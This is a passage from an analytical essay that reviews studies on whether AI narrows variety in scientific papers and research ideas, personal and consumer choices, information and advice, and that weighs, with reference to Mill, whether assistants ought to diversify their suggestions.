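The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Two randomly chosen papers have very little in common, even if 1% of each one's text echoes some other recent paper. An average over random pairs can therefore miss an increase in near-duplicates that a search for close matches can find, even if the field as a whole is as broad as before. Together, the studies suggest that papers repeat each other more in places, but that scientific fields haven't generally narrowed since ChatGPT's release.

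Studies that identify AI-assisted papers individually find that they are more conventional in some respects. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more AI use in computer science abstracts that closely resemble another abstract. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers. Those that a detection program classed as AI-assisted each covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the centre of those topics. They also cited more papers, from a wider range of subjects. Their authors may have read more broadly while writing more conventionally, or a chatbot may have suggested references that they barely used.

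Some of this convergence probably comes from researchers using AI to help with their English. In the health informatics study, AI-assisted papers more often had a first author based outside the English-speaking world. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved closer to American writing style than comparable papers in the same journal and year. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that abstracts by authors in countries where English isn't dominant became less novel relative to other authors' abstracts. If only the style has changed, science may lose little and gain contributors who would otherwise have struggled to publish.

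### How varied are AI-generated research ideas?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas or to review them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed.

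Published AI research shows the same combination of individual novelty and collective sameness. If a thousand laboratories each picked one of those 200 ideas at random, about five would work on each idea. The true number of different ideas might be higher, because the researchers counted ideas as duplicates when their embedding similarity reached 0.8, and different ideas on the same topic can score that high in some embedding models. The model they used is also more than two years old.

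High ratings for novelty don't guarantee that an idea will work. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either the AI or a human expert. Once reviewers saw the results, scores fell further for the AI's ideas than for the experts', and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared.

### Too few ideas or too few tests?

If AI makes ideas plentiful, the number of experiments scientists can run may limit exploration more than the number of ideas they have. Qian and colleagues point out that discoveries also depend on collecting data, running experiments and coordinating people, and that language models don't directly remove many of those constraints.

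More suggestions from AI won't necessarily lead to more exploration. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a year will test ten ideas whether it has 20 or 200.

Choosing what to test then becomes more important. If laboratories each have 200 varied ideas but all ask the same model to rank them, they may all run the same ten experiments. Variety in how they choose would help more than a longer list of ideas.

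Reviewing can also become a bottleneck. Euronews (2025) describes a Cornell University study in which language models helped scientists produce more papers but made it harder for reviewers and funders to tell which ones mattered. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison to widening a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

### Choosing grants by lottery

Funders can protect unusual projects by awarding some grants at random. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers first reject the proposals that aren't good enough. They may also fund the few they consider outstanding. The funder then draws lots among the rest.

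Unusual proposals tend to divide reviewers, so their average scores are often middling. Suppose a funder receives 60 sound proposals and can afford 20 grants. Ten of the proposals are unusual, and all ten score just below the top 20. If the funder goes by score alone, it funds none of the unusual proposals. If it funds the top ten and chooses the other ten by lottery from the remaining 50, each unusual proposal has a 20% chance, and on average two are funded.

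If reviewers can reliably tell the eleventh-best proposal from the fiftieth, the lottery will often replace a better project with a worse one, but if the differences in their scores are mostly noise, it lowers the quality of funded projects by almost nothing. This is why the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the cut-off that its reviewers can't separate.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. In a survey of applicants, 63% supported using a lottery for those grants, but only 40% supported it for other grants. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and reported more applications and a wider range of successful applicants. Other things may have changed at the same time, and a wider range of applicants doesn't necessarily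 mean a wider range of ideas.

There is much less evidence on whether lotteries lead to more original discoveries. But lotteries make the question easier to study, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers, as with Levitt's coin. A funder could follow both groups for ten years and compare what they discovered.

A funding lottery can protect only the unusual proposals that scientists submit. If language models are making proposals more conventional, as Qian and colleagues' results suggest, fewer unusual projects will enter the draw.

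## Does AI make personal choices more alike?

When AI chooses films, holidays or jobs for people, its effect on variety depends largely on how much information it has about them. With none, it tends to pick whatever is popular. With information about their tastes, it may pick more unusual things but from a narrower range. Nearly all the evidence concerns consumer taste. Researchers have studied what models recommend about careers, universities and relationships, but have hardly begun to measure whether people's decisions in these areas are becoming more alike.

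### Choosing between two things you already like

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (2025, revised 2026), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues tested AI *agents*, which act on a person's behalf instead of only giving advice. Their first study used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers arranged 100 pages that the user followed into 50 pairs, and GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. One user, for example, followed both Beyoncé and a page called Grilling Out.

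The researchers gave a generic agent no information about the user. They gave a personalized agent the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

The user already liked both pages, so the test shows which of a person's existing interests an agent favours. Matz and colleagues called a choice *distinctive* if few other users followed the page. In their data, Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69. If someone likes both and the agent keeps picking Eminem, that person's choices start to look more like everybody else's.

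Both agents slightly favored popular pages. The generic agent lowered distinctiveness by d = 0.21 and the personalized agent by d = 0.08. An effect of 0.08 means that an agent's selection would be more mainstream than a random one only about 52% of the time.

The personalized agent reduced breadth more than the generic one. The chosen pages became less evenly spread across topics such as music, sport and television, by 0.31 with the personalized agent and 0.21 with the generic one. Variety in the typical personalities of the pages' followers fell by 0.09 with the personalized agent and rose by 0.12 with the generic one.

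The weakness of this study is that it compares AI with chance rather than with people. A person choosing between Beyoncé and Grilling Out might also lean towards Beyoncé, so we can't tell whether the agents favoured popular pages more than users would have.

### Films, books and podcasts

The second study compared agents' choices with those of real people. Matz and colleagues showed 348 people catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and asked them to pick 10 to 15 of each. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number from the same catalogues. The personalized agent used a 20-line profile based on the person's ChatGPT history. The researchers measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were on sites such as Goodreads. They measured breadth by how evenly the choices covered genres and by how much the items' descriptions differed in meaning, which they call psychological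 diversity.

The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own (d = −2.20). The agent's list would be more mainstream than a person's over nine times out of ten. But its choices were also somewhat broader, by 0.29 on both measures. The personalized agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own (0.74), about as evenly spread across genres, and slightly narrower in psychological diversity (−0.18).

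These results show a trade-off rather than a uniform loss of variety. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz explains that language models predict what is most likely, which is by definition average. That explanation fits the generic agent well, but the personalized agent picked less popular things than people picked for themselves.

The generic agent's lists are probably broad because it has no information about whether you prefer thrillers or romances. It therefore picks famous titles of several kinds, as a newspaper's list of the year's best films does. Most people have favourite genres and choose less evenly, so some loss of variety just reflects their taste. Picking from the catalogue at random would have produced broader and more distinctive lists than people's own, but presumably with many films they didn't want to see.

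Distinctiveness in this study also doesn't measure diversity between people, since a thousand users could all get the same little-known documentary and still score as distinctive. The 0.74 shows that the agent chose less popular items, but not that its users' choices differed more from one another. The generic agent may be worse for diversity than its score suggests, because its requests differed only in the number of titles, so it probably gave many people nearly the same list.

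### Why choosing one item at a time narrows the range

Matz and colleagues also varied what the agents knew and whether they picked the whole list at once or one title at a time. The table shows the difference in breadth between the agents' choices and people's own, as values of d. Negative values mean the agent chose more narrowly.

| What the agent knew | Genres, all at once | Genres, one at a time | Descriptions, all at once | Descriptions, one at a time |
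|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.29 | −0.80 | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Profile from ChatGPT history | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| The person's choices in the same catalogue | −0.04 | −1.58 | −0.29 | −1.04 |
| Both profile and choices | −0.02 | −0.83 | +0.03 | −0.65 |

Every agent chose more narrowly when it picked one title at a time than when it made a whole list. A likely reason is that an agent can balance a list, but when picking one title it only has to find the best match. Suppose you choose dramas 60% of the time and comedies 40%. A list of ten that reflects your taste has six dramas and four comedies, but an agent that picks from the genre you choose most often each time gives you ten dramas.

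Knowing someone's past choices made this worse because the agent added each new pick to the record that guided the next one. If you had chosen five thrillers and the agent added a sixth, your record looked even more like a thriller fan's. When agents made all their picks at once, this feedback couldn't occur, and the picks of agents that knew a person's past choices were not detectably narrower than the picks of agents that had only the profile.

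Matz and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time selection and domain-specific histories also worsen the loss of distinctiveness, but their figures on this are less consistent. Agents that knew only a person's past choices were less distinctive than people when the agents picked everything at once (−0.20) but more distinctive when they picked one title at a time (0.49).

The result for breadth matters because people usually want one film for tonight, not twelve for the coming months. An assistant that remembers its past suggestions could treat separate requests as one list and balance it.

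With most agents, people who picked unusual or varied items themselves were also no more likely than others to be given such items. A short profile can record that someone likes crime dramas without recording that they also watch silent films and cookery shows. The agents were also prompted to choose whatever "aligns most with their preferences", which encourages safe picks.

Agents that saw a person's past choices did better at this, especially when they picked the whole list at once. They had an advantage, because the researchers compared their picks with the same choices they had just seen. Still, showing agents past choices and having them pick the whole list at once looks promising. This combination distinguished adventurous people from cautious ones and narrowed their choices much less than picking one title at a time.

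Several limitations make it hard to generalize far from these studies. They used only OpenAI's models, and the agents chose alone, whereas most people who consult a chatbot see some suggestions and then decide. The studies didn't follow participants over time, so we don't know whether a narrow range of choices narrows further or whether people get bored and ask for something else. Participants also didn't report whether they enjoyed what the agents picked.

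Advice may have less effect than delegation. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, while others saw it in an order that ChatGPT had based on general appeal or on their own profile. The order made almost no difference to how varied or distinctive their choices were. But participants could still browse all 150 items, while a chatbot might mention only five.

### Shopping, travel and restaurants

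In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had three models each choose one of eight products for a shopper with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories, such as staplers, the agents never chose certain brands. The experiment can't show that agents would make purchases more alike, because it didn't include human shoppers, who also favour some brands.

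The differences between models would preserve some variety as long as shoppers used different ones, but an update to one model could change the purchases of everyone using it at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's choices shifted substantially, and it went from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. Sellers can also exploit such shared preferences. In the same experiments, an AI that rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the agents raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

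*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but adds that researchers have barely explored how this would affect consumer markets.

AI travel recommendations also tend to favour well-known places. In *SynthTRIPs* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended cities from a list of 200, and 79% of its recommendations were highly popular destinations. When the requests were for less popular places, the figure was still 77%. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) found that recommendations for Northern and Western Europe covered only a few specific cities. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether travellers went where the AI suggested.

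*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) calculates how restaurant visits and revenue in five cities would shift between types of food and between brands if 10% of dining decisions followed AI recommendations. But the 10% is an assumption, and the simulation doesn't account for people who try a recommended restaurant, dislike it and go elsewhere next time.

### When similar choices are better choices

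People can benefit when their financial choices become more alike. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year.

A third of the real respondents owned no shares. In the simulation, nearly everyone invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Standard economic theory recommends both, so most people would probably benefit from making these choices, even though their finances would look more like everyone else's.

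The advice may also lead people to make the same mistake. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of a person's assets, which is consistent with a popular rule of thumb. In Choukhmane and colleagues' comparison model, almost nobody withdrew so little. If that model is right, a generation of retirees could follow the same advice and spend less than they could afford.

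GPT-5.2 adapted its advice to what people wrote. When requests mentioned financial hardship, it recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower. But some of the variation was unjustified. It recommended larger shareholdings to men than to women, and about a third of that gap remained when the requests differed only in the stated gender.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) found less tailoring when they gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. They scored how much each pair of clients' portfolios overlapped, and the average scores imply that two clients of GPT-4o had about 41% of their money in the same products, compared with 53% for two clients of the newer GPT-5.4. In most of the models, a client's stated tolerance for risk affected the portfolio far more than their income, age or plans.

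When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, the shared portion rose to about 60%, and the model spread each client's money slightly more widely. As in the toy recommender example, each person's range grew while the differences between people shrank. Ross and Lo suggest that the searches drew the model towards a common set of current products.

Some overlap is harmless, because a broad index fund can suit many different people. Overlap is riskier when everyone buys the same few shares. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) calculated that if investors all followed one model's stock picks, 31.57% of their money would go to Apple. Such concentration seems less likely when people ask how to invest rather than which shares to buy, since GPT-5.2 recommended mainly diversified funds in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation. However, their results assume that people follow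 the advice, which the study didn't test.

### Chatbots compared with web search

People also use chatbots to learn about a subject before they decide. If everyone reads the same few facts, their decisions may become more alike even when the chatbot recommends nothing.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of information in chatbot answers. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and K-pop. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. They then broke the answers into about 70 million individual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic.

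GPT-5 had the most varied answers, with an effective number of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was at least 18.7% *less* varied than Google, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because their sample captured less of the variety in the web pages than in the models' answers.

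The comparison is about what a large group of people could learn rather than what one person does learn. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who reads one good chatbot answer might well see more distinct claims than someone who opens the first search result. The study also didn't score the claims for accuracy, and some of the extra variety on the web may be nonsense.

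Wright and colleagues also found that newer models generally produced a wider range of claims than older ones in three of the four model families they tested, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Giving models web pages raised the effective number by about 656, from an average of about 940. In Ross and Lo's experiment, however, web search made the advice more alike, so its effect may depend on whether the model uses the results to describe a subject or to choose the best option.

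Larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries with enough data, the models' claims about the country reflected the English Wikipedia more than the Wikipedia in the local language.

### Careers, universities and relationships

Studies of AI and life decisions mostly examine what models write, not what people then do. They also show that treating people differently isn't always an improvement.

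*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that models recommended different universities depending on how wealthy a user seemed. One model, Mistral, recommended universities to poorer users that scored 41% lower on reputation than those it recommended to richer users. This makes people's choices more diverse, but it could steer poorer students away from universities that would have offered them a scholarship.

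*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found the opposite problem in career essays written by a language model. With a neutral prompt, the model gave stereotypically male jobs to 67.5% of both the men and the women it wrote about, and almost never gave anyone a stereotypically female job. With a deliberately biased prompt, it gave 93.5% of the women stereotypically female jobs. Neither result seems to reflect what each person wants.

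Relationship advice from AI also seems to follow a pattern. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that models' answers to personal questions were closer than human answers to four stock themes: self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with comments on a Reddit relationship forum. Where commenters agreed most, the top comments overwhelmingly told the person to leave, while the models' replies acknowledged the person's feelings and avoided saying what to do.

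The forum's advice was fairly uniform too, but one cautious chatbot can reach far more people than one forum. If undecided people tend to be happier after making a change, as Levitt's coin-toss study suggests, a chatbot that hedges with everyone could leave many of them undecided.

How much this matters depends on whether people act on the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial of 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who did, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and someone who had already planned to see a doctor could truthfully say they followed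 advice to see one.

Longer studies have so far looked at other questions. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The study measured how close participants felt to the chatbot, how much they disclosed and how much they relied on it, but not whether their decisions became more alike.

People may also value advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding on a donation rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final decisions were no different from those of people who received no advice.

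## Should an assistant offer more varied suggestions?

Adding variety makes most sense when several options are about equally good, as with baby names, films or story ideas. Two experiments suggest that varied AI help can leave people's work about as diverse as it would be without AI, but both are too small to settle the question. The benefit depends mostly on different people getting different suggestions, so some may get better advice than others.

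An assistant might offer more varied suggestions because people's tastes differ, and because a wider range may include something a person would never have found alone. A more ambitious claim is that people discover how to live well by trying different ways of living, and that everybody loses if they all try the same one.

### Mill's experiments of living

This claim comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people are as fallible about how to live as they are about anything else, so it is useful to have "different experiments of living". He thought people should be free to try unusual ways of life at their own risk, as long as they don't harm others. Everyone else can then see how these experiments turn out.

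Mill treats custom as evidence of what has worked before, and thinks it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything yet. But the experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. A sound custom may also be wrong for an unusual person. And people who follow a custom only because it is the custom get no practice in choosing. All of this applies to a chatbot's most typical answer, which is often close to a summary of custom.

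He also thinks few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but those few people are valuable because others can copy them. Bandit theory supports the same conclusion when one visitor tries a new restaurant and a thousand others hear about it.

Another of Mill's arguments would hold even if nobody learned from anyone else. He says a coat fits only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thinks it is harder to fit someone with a life than with a coat. An assistant can work like a tailor, by learning about the person, or like a warehouse, by showing them a wide range of options.

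Mill's argument supports adding variety only up to a point. He wants people to try a way of life "when any one thinks fit", and he allows even a genius only the "freedom to point out the way". That supports mentioning unusual options but not pushing people towards them. Mill also values the act of choosing. If an assistant suggested a different baby name to each of a thousand parents and they all accepted without thinking, the names would be diverse, but nobody would have exercised judgement.

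The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a more personal reading of Mill in 1991, taking his own life as the model experiment. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses her reading. Mill's father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they caused. Mill later had an emotional crisis and found no remedy in Bentham's theory, which Anderson treats as evidence against the theory. In her view, an idea of the good life passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and if it can explain both the crisis and the recovery.

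According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill recovered partly through friendships with Thomas Carlyle and Samuel Coleridge, who introduced him to Romantic and conservative writing. Because this writing was outside his reading history, an assistant that chose books for the young Mill from that history would probably have recommended more Bentham instead.

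On Anderson's reading, an experiment in living can take years, and the person has to reflect on how it went. A varied list of suggestions can start such an experiment but can't carry it out. In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) argues that a society can justify its arrangements partly by its members' ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. In this more social version, the results have to reach other people.

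### Ten AI personas

Doshi and Hauser's writers may have produced similar stories because GPT-4 gave them similar ideas. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman tested whether more varied ideas would prevent this. They had ChatGPT create ten fictional authors by randomly combining traits such as cultural background, thinking style and literary taste. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots in each author's style. The most distinctive author was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots involved a floating hotel drifting into space and aliens who communicated through balloon animals.

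On a scale where identical texts score 100, plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9. Plots by the same persona averaged 87.4, and plots from Doshi and Hauser's plain prompt averaged 91.0.

Wan and Kalman then analysed stories by 97 people in the UK. Some wrote unaided, some could ask for one plot, and others could ask for up to five. The software picked these plots at random from the pool of 300. For each group that could ask for plots, the table shows how much more similar the stories were to their group's average than unaided stories were to theirs, in points out of 100.

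| | Doshi and Hauser (293 writers) | Ten personas (97 writers) |
|---|---|---|
| One AI idea | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five AI ideas | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither figure for the personas differs significantly from zero, but Wan and Kalman calculated that the study had only a 55% chance of detecting differences as large as those it observed. One of their analyses suggested that a single persona's idea made stories more varied than unaided ones, but a more cautious version didn't confirm this. Increases in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's are unlikely, however, because the experiment's confidence intervals extend to increases of only about 0.5 and 0.6 points.

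It's less clear that the personas caused the difference. No writers in the new experiment received ideas from the plain prompt, so the comparison is between two experiments with different participants. GPT-4o also wrote all of a persona's plots in response to one request and could avoid repeating itself, whereas GPT-4 answered the plain prompt 30 separate times. This may be why even plots by a single persona were more varied than the plain ones.

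Nobody rated the quality of the new stories either, so we don't know whether ideas from the personas would improve people's writing as much as ideas from the plain prompt did.

### Two assistants instead of one

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of variety, in which each writer hears from two advisers. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone. Others had one general assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which commented on their draft as they wrote.

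A third group used both models at once, each in a different role. On the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. On the creative essay, one encouraged imagination and the other worked on structure. The researchers recruited 419 people, but only 247 passed the attention check and produced two usable essays.

They then extracted each essay's main points and compared them with the points other people made about the same topic. The table also shows how much quality improved over writing alone, on a scale from 1 to 5.

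| | Similarity of main points | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

People's ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than without AI, but about as varied with two assistants as without AI. However, the difference in variety between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The pair may have been slightly less useful, but the difference in quality could also be due to chance. GPT-5.2 graded the essays even though it was also one of the assistants, but its scores on a sample agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

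Participants with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than participants with one did. One said that suggestions popping up from ChatGPT and then from Claude were distracting and made them less sure of their direction. But participants with one assistant were the least confident about writing well on their own later.

The experiment used different models and also gave them different roles, so it can't show which change produced the variety. Conflicting advice may also have forced people to make up their own minds, which would fit both the confusion and the variety.

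### What recommender systems found

Recommender systems have been showing people unfamiliar things for longer than AI assistants have, and their trials involve far more people. In the 2019 Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues, the company's only aim was to get people to play more podcasts. Personalized lists increased variety between listeners by 6.0% compared with lists of popular podcasts. Among people who played at least one podcast, variety within a person was 11.5% lower with personalized lists. This second figure may not reflect a change in anyone's habits, because personalization also attracted listeners who would otherwise have played nothing.

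Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied deliberate exploration on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Ordinary trials tend to undervalue exploration because viewers watch less when they are shown videos they may not like, and if a new video finds an audience, the comparison group benefits too. Su and colleagues therefore divided up the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos.

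In one group, the platform reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it competed with the rest without this help. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group collected 10,000 further positive responses, and the increase was similar for those that reached 10 million. Through exploration, the platform had found videos that people liked and that its usual system would have missed.

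Su and colleagues tested whether this matters to viewers by hiding a random part of the collection from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied users each day fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that a larger supply of successful videos would make people more satisfied. That is plausible, but removing videos people already enjoy isn't quite the reverse of adding untested ones.

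Later trials have mostly found small gains. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a test on 10% of the users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, in which a language model suggested new interests based on people's recent searches. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, while measures of engagement rose by 0.3% or less. *DEGR* (2026) describes a test of only seven days on the homepage of the retailer JD, in which a new ranking system raised the click rate by 1.22% with a rule for diverse exploration and by 0.72% without it.

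More clicks don't necessarily mean people are better off. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. The researchers think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. The reminders revealed this preference, and the system kept recommending celebrity videos for weeks after the campaign ended. The campaign succeeded as exploration, but people may have slept less because of it.

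A video platform records whether you watch to the end, so every unusual suggestion provides some information. A chatbot rarely receives information about what people did with its advice, so varying its suggestions can serve different tastes but produces much less knowledge.

### One varied list or many different ones?

Giving people different lists makes their choices differ far more than giving everyone the same varied list. Suppose an assistant knows 200 good names and gives a thousand parents the same ten. If 55% take the first name and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, two randomly chosen parents have a 32.5% chance of picking the same name, so the effective number of options is about three. If the assistant instead draws ten names at random for each parent, that chance falls to 0.5% and the effective number rises to 200, even if every parent takes the first name on their list.

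The persona experiment worked in this second way, because each writer's ideas came from a separate random draw. If everyone had seen the same five plots, the other 295 would have added no variety. A random draw also works without the assistant remembering its other conversations, but it needs a large pool of good options and a fair way to draw from them. Ordinary software should probably make the draw, given how often Claude Opus 4.5 picked Marcus.

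The two-assistant experiment is a partial exception. Everyone in that group had the same pair of models, yet their ideas stayed about as varied as those of people writing alone. But the assistants were commenting on drafts that already differed, whereas people who ask a chatbot for a name have often written nothing yet.

Personalization, as on Spotify, can also make lists differ from person to person, but it probably narrows the range each person gets. An assistant could avoid some of this narrowing by adding one or two suggestions unrelated to the person's history.

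### Objections

Long lists are tiring, and someone who asks for a restaurant may not want to read about twelve options. The confusion among people with two assistants supports this objection, and *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that novelty can stop being useful to people well before a recommender's usual performance measures collapse. But an assistant can give different people different suggestions without giving anyone more of them. It could also save longer lists for people who want to browse. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a similar YouTube system, which takes account of whether a viewer wants something new or something familiar.

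**Some questions have one right answer.** Suppose a thousand people ask the same factual question. The assistant's best answer has a 90% chance of being right and its second-best a 6% chance. If everyone gets the best answer, 900 people are right on average. If half get each answer, 480 are. The split raises the chance that somebody is right from 90% to 96%, but this is useful only if people compare answers afterwards. The assistant would do better to give everyone the best answer and say how uncertain it is.

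Kumar and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment, which suggests that variety may help little by itself. In it, 315 people practised two problems and then solved two similar ones alone. Those who practised with two AI "classmates", which disagreed because each made a different kind of mistake, later solved about 48% of the problems. People who had no help solved 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was 59% with an AI tutor and 65% with both the tutor and the classmates. Seeing different mistakes may be useful when a tutor is there to correct them, but the gain from adding classmates to the tutor wasn't statistically significant either.

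An assistant should add variety only where it has good reason to think that several answers are acceptable. It will sometimes misjudge this, and a mistake would do much more harm with a drug dose than with a baby name.

**Choosing what counts as diverse is a way of steering people.** If you ask where to live, an assistant could vary the climate, the cost or the politics of the places it suggests, and you would see different towns depending on which it chose. Wan and Kalman began by asking ChatGPT how creative personas might differ, so its answer shaped the stories people wrote.

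An assistant can't be neutral by giving a single top answer, because that steers people even more than offering varied suggestions. But not every kind of variety is equally harmless. Avoiding overused names takes a fairly modest judgement about what is good for people, while deciding which religions or careers deserve more followers takes a much larger one. Schliesser contrasts Mill with Robert Owen, an industrialist who ran the village of New Lanark as an experiment and drilled its workers in his own principles. Assigning people to ways of life to see what happens would be closer to Owen's approach than to Mill's. Letting users say which differences matter to them would avoid much of this problem.

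**Culture has survived standardization before.** Mill complained in 1859 that people "now read the same things, listen to the same things". He blamed education, trade and better communications, among other causes, and feared that Europe would stop progressing. Europe kept progressing, which should make us doubt predictions that chatbots will stop culture from developing.

The objection is weaker when the precaution is as easy as varying a list of names, since culture can survive and still lose something. Newspapers and bestseller lists also show people what everyone else is reading, so those who want to be different know what to avoid. People talking privately with a chatbot can't see what it suggests to others.

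**Competition and better incentives may not be enough on their own.** If people used many different models, no single model would have so much influence. But in the writing experiment, the people with one assistant were randomly assigned either Claude or ChatGPT, and their ideas still became more alike. They might have converged even more if all of them had used the same model, but two competitors were evidently not enough to prevent it. Incentives also help, but Jo and Raghavan found that AI users rewarded for originality still produced less varied work than people writing alone. Both remedies can be combined with more varied suggestions.

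### Is it fair to give people different advice?

If two names are equally good, an assistant can suggest Otto to one family and Elowen to another without leaving either worse off. But when one option is better, varying the suggestions harms the people who get the worse one. Suppose two savings accounts are equally safe, but one pays 4% and the other 3.5%. Anyone with £10,000 whom the assistant sends to the worse account loses £50 a year. That person gains nothing from other people choosing differently, so an assistant shouldn't recommend the worse account for the sake of variety.

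The question is harder when options are scarce. An adviser might avoid the kind of crowding seen in the Danish job-search trial by spreading people across more occupations, but some people would then hear about better jobs than others.

How the assistant decides who gets which suggestion therefore matters. A random draw at least gives everyone the same chance of getting the best one, unlike a choice based on a person's apparent wealth or gender. Recommending less reputable universities to students who seem poor, as one model did, is worse than giving everyone the same advice. Differences based on what people say they want are easier to defend.

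Giving everyone the same first suggestion and varying only the rest removes most of the benefit of variety. If 55% of the thousand parents still take the first name, two parents chosen at random have about a 30% chance of picking the same one, compared with 32.5% when the whole list is identical. This approach suits questions about money and health, where the best answer matters more than diversity, but for names and stories the assistant might as well vary the whole list.

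An assistant that varies its suggestions should also tell people that it does. Otherwise, two friends who compare their different answers may conclude that the assistant thinks less of one of them. The assistant could briefly mention that there are many other good options and offer to show more, so that either friend could see what the other saw. Leaving out a clear favourite for the sake of variety is much harder to justify, because the assistant would be withholding its best suggestion.

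## Should an assistant hold back its best answer or choose at random?

An assistant can reasonably ask for a person's own ideas before offering any, and it can let chance decide between options it considers equally good. Choosing at random does little harm if the person wants it. Giving someone advice the assistant believes is worse, so that other people can learn from the result, is much harder to defend. It is acceptable only if that person has agreed and has little to lose.

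### Asking for the person's own idea first

When a parent asks for baby names, an assistant could ask, "Do you have any in mind?" The metaphor experiment suggests this might help, because people who thought of their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanations kept nearly all their variety. But those writers couldn't ask the AI for metaphors, whereas a parent who answers the question will still want suggestions.

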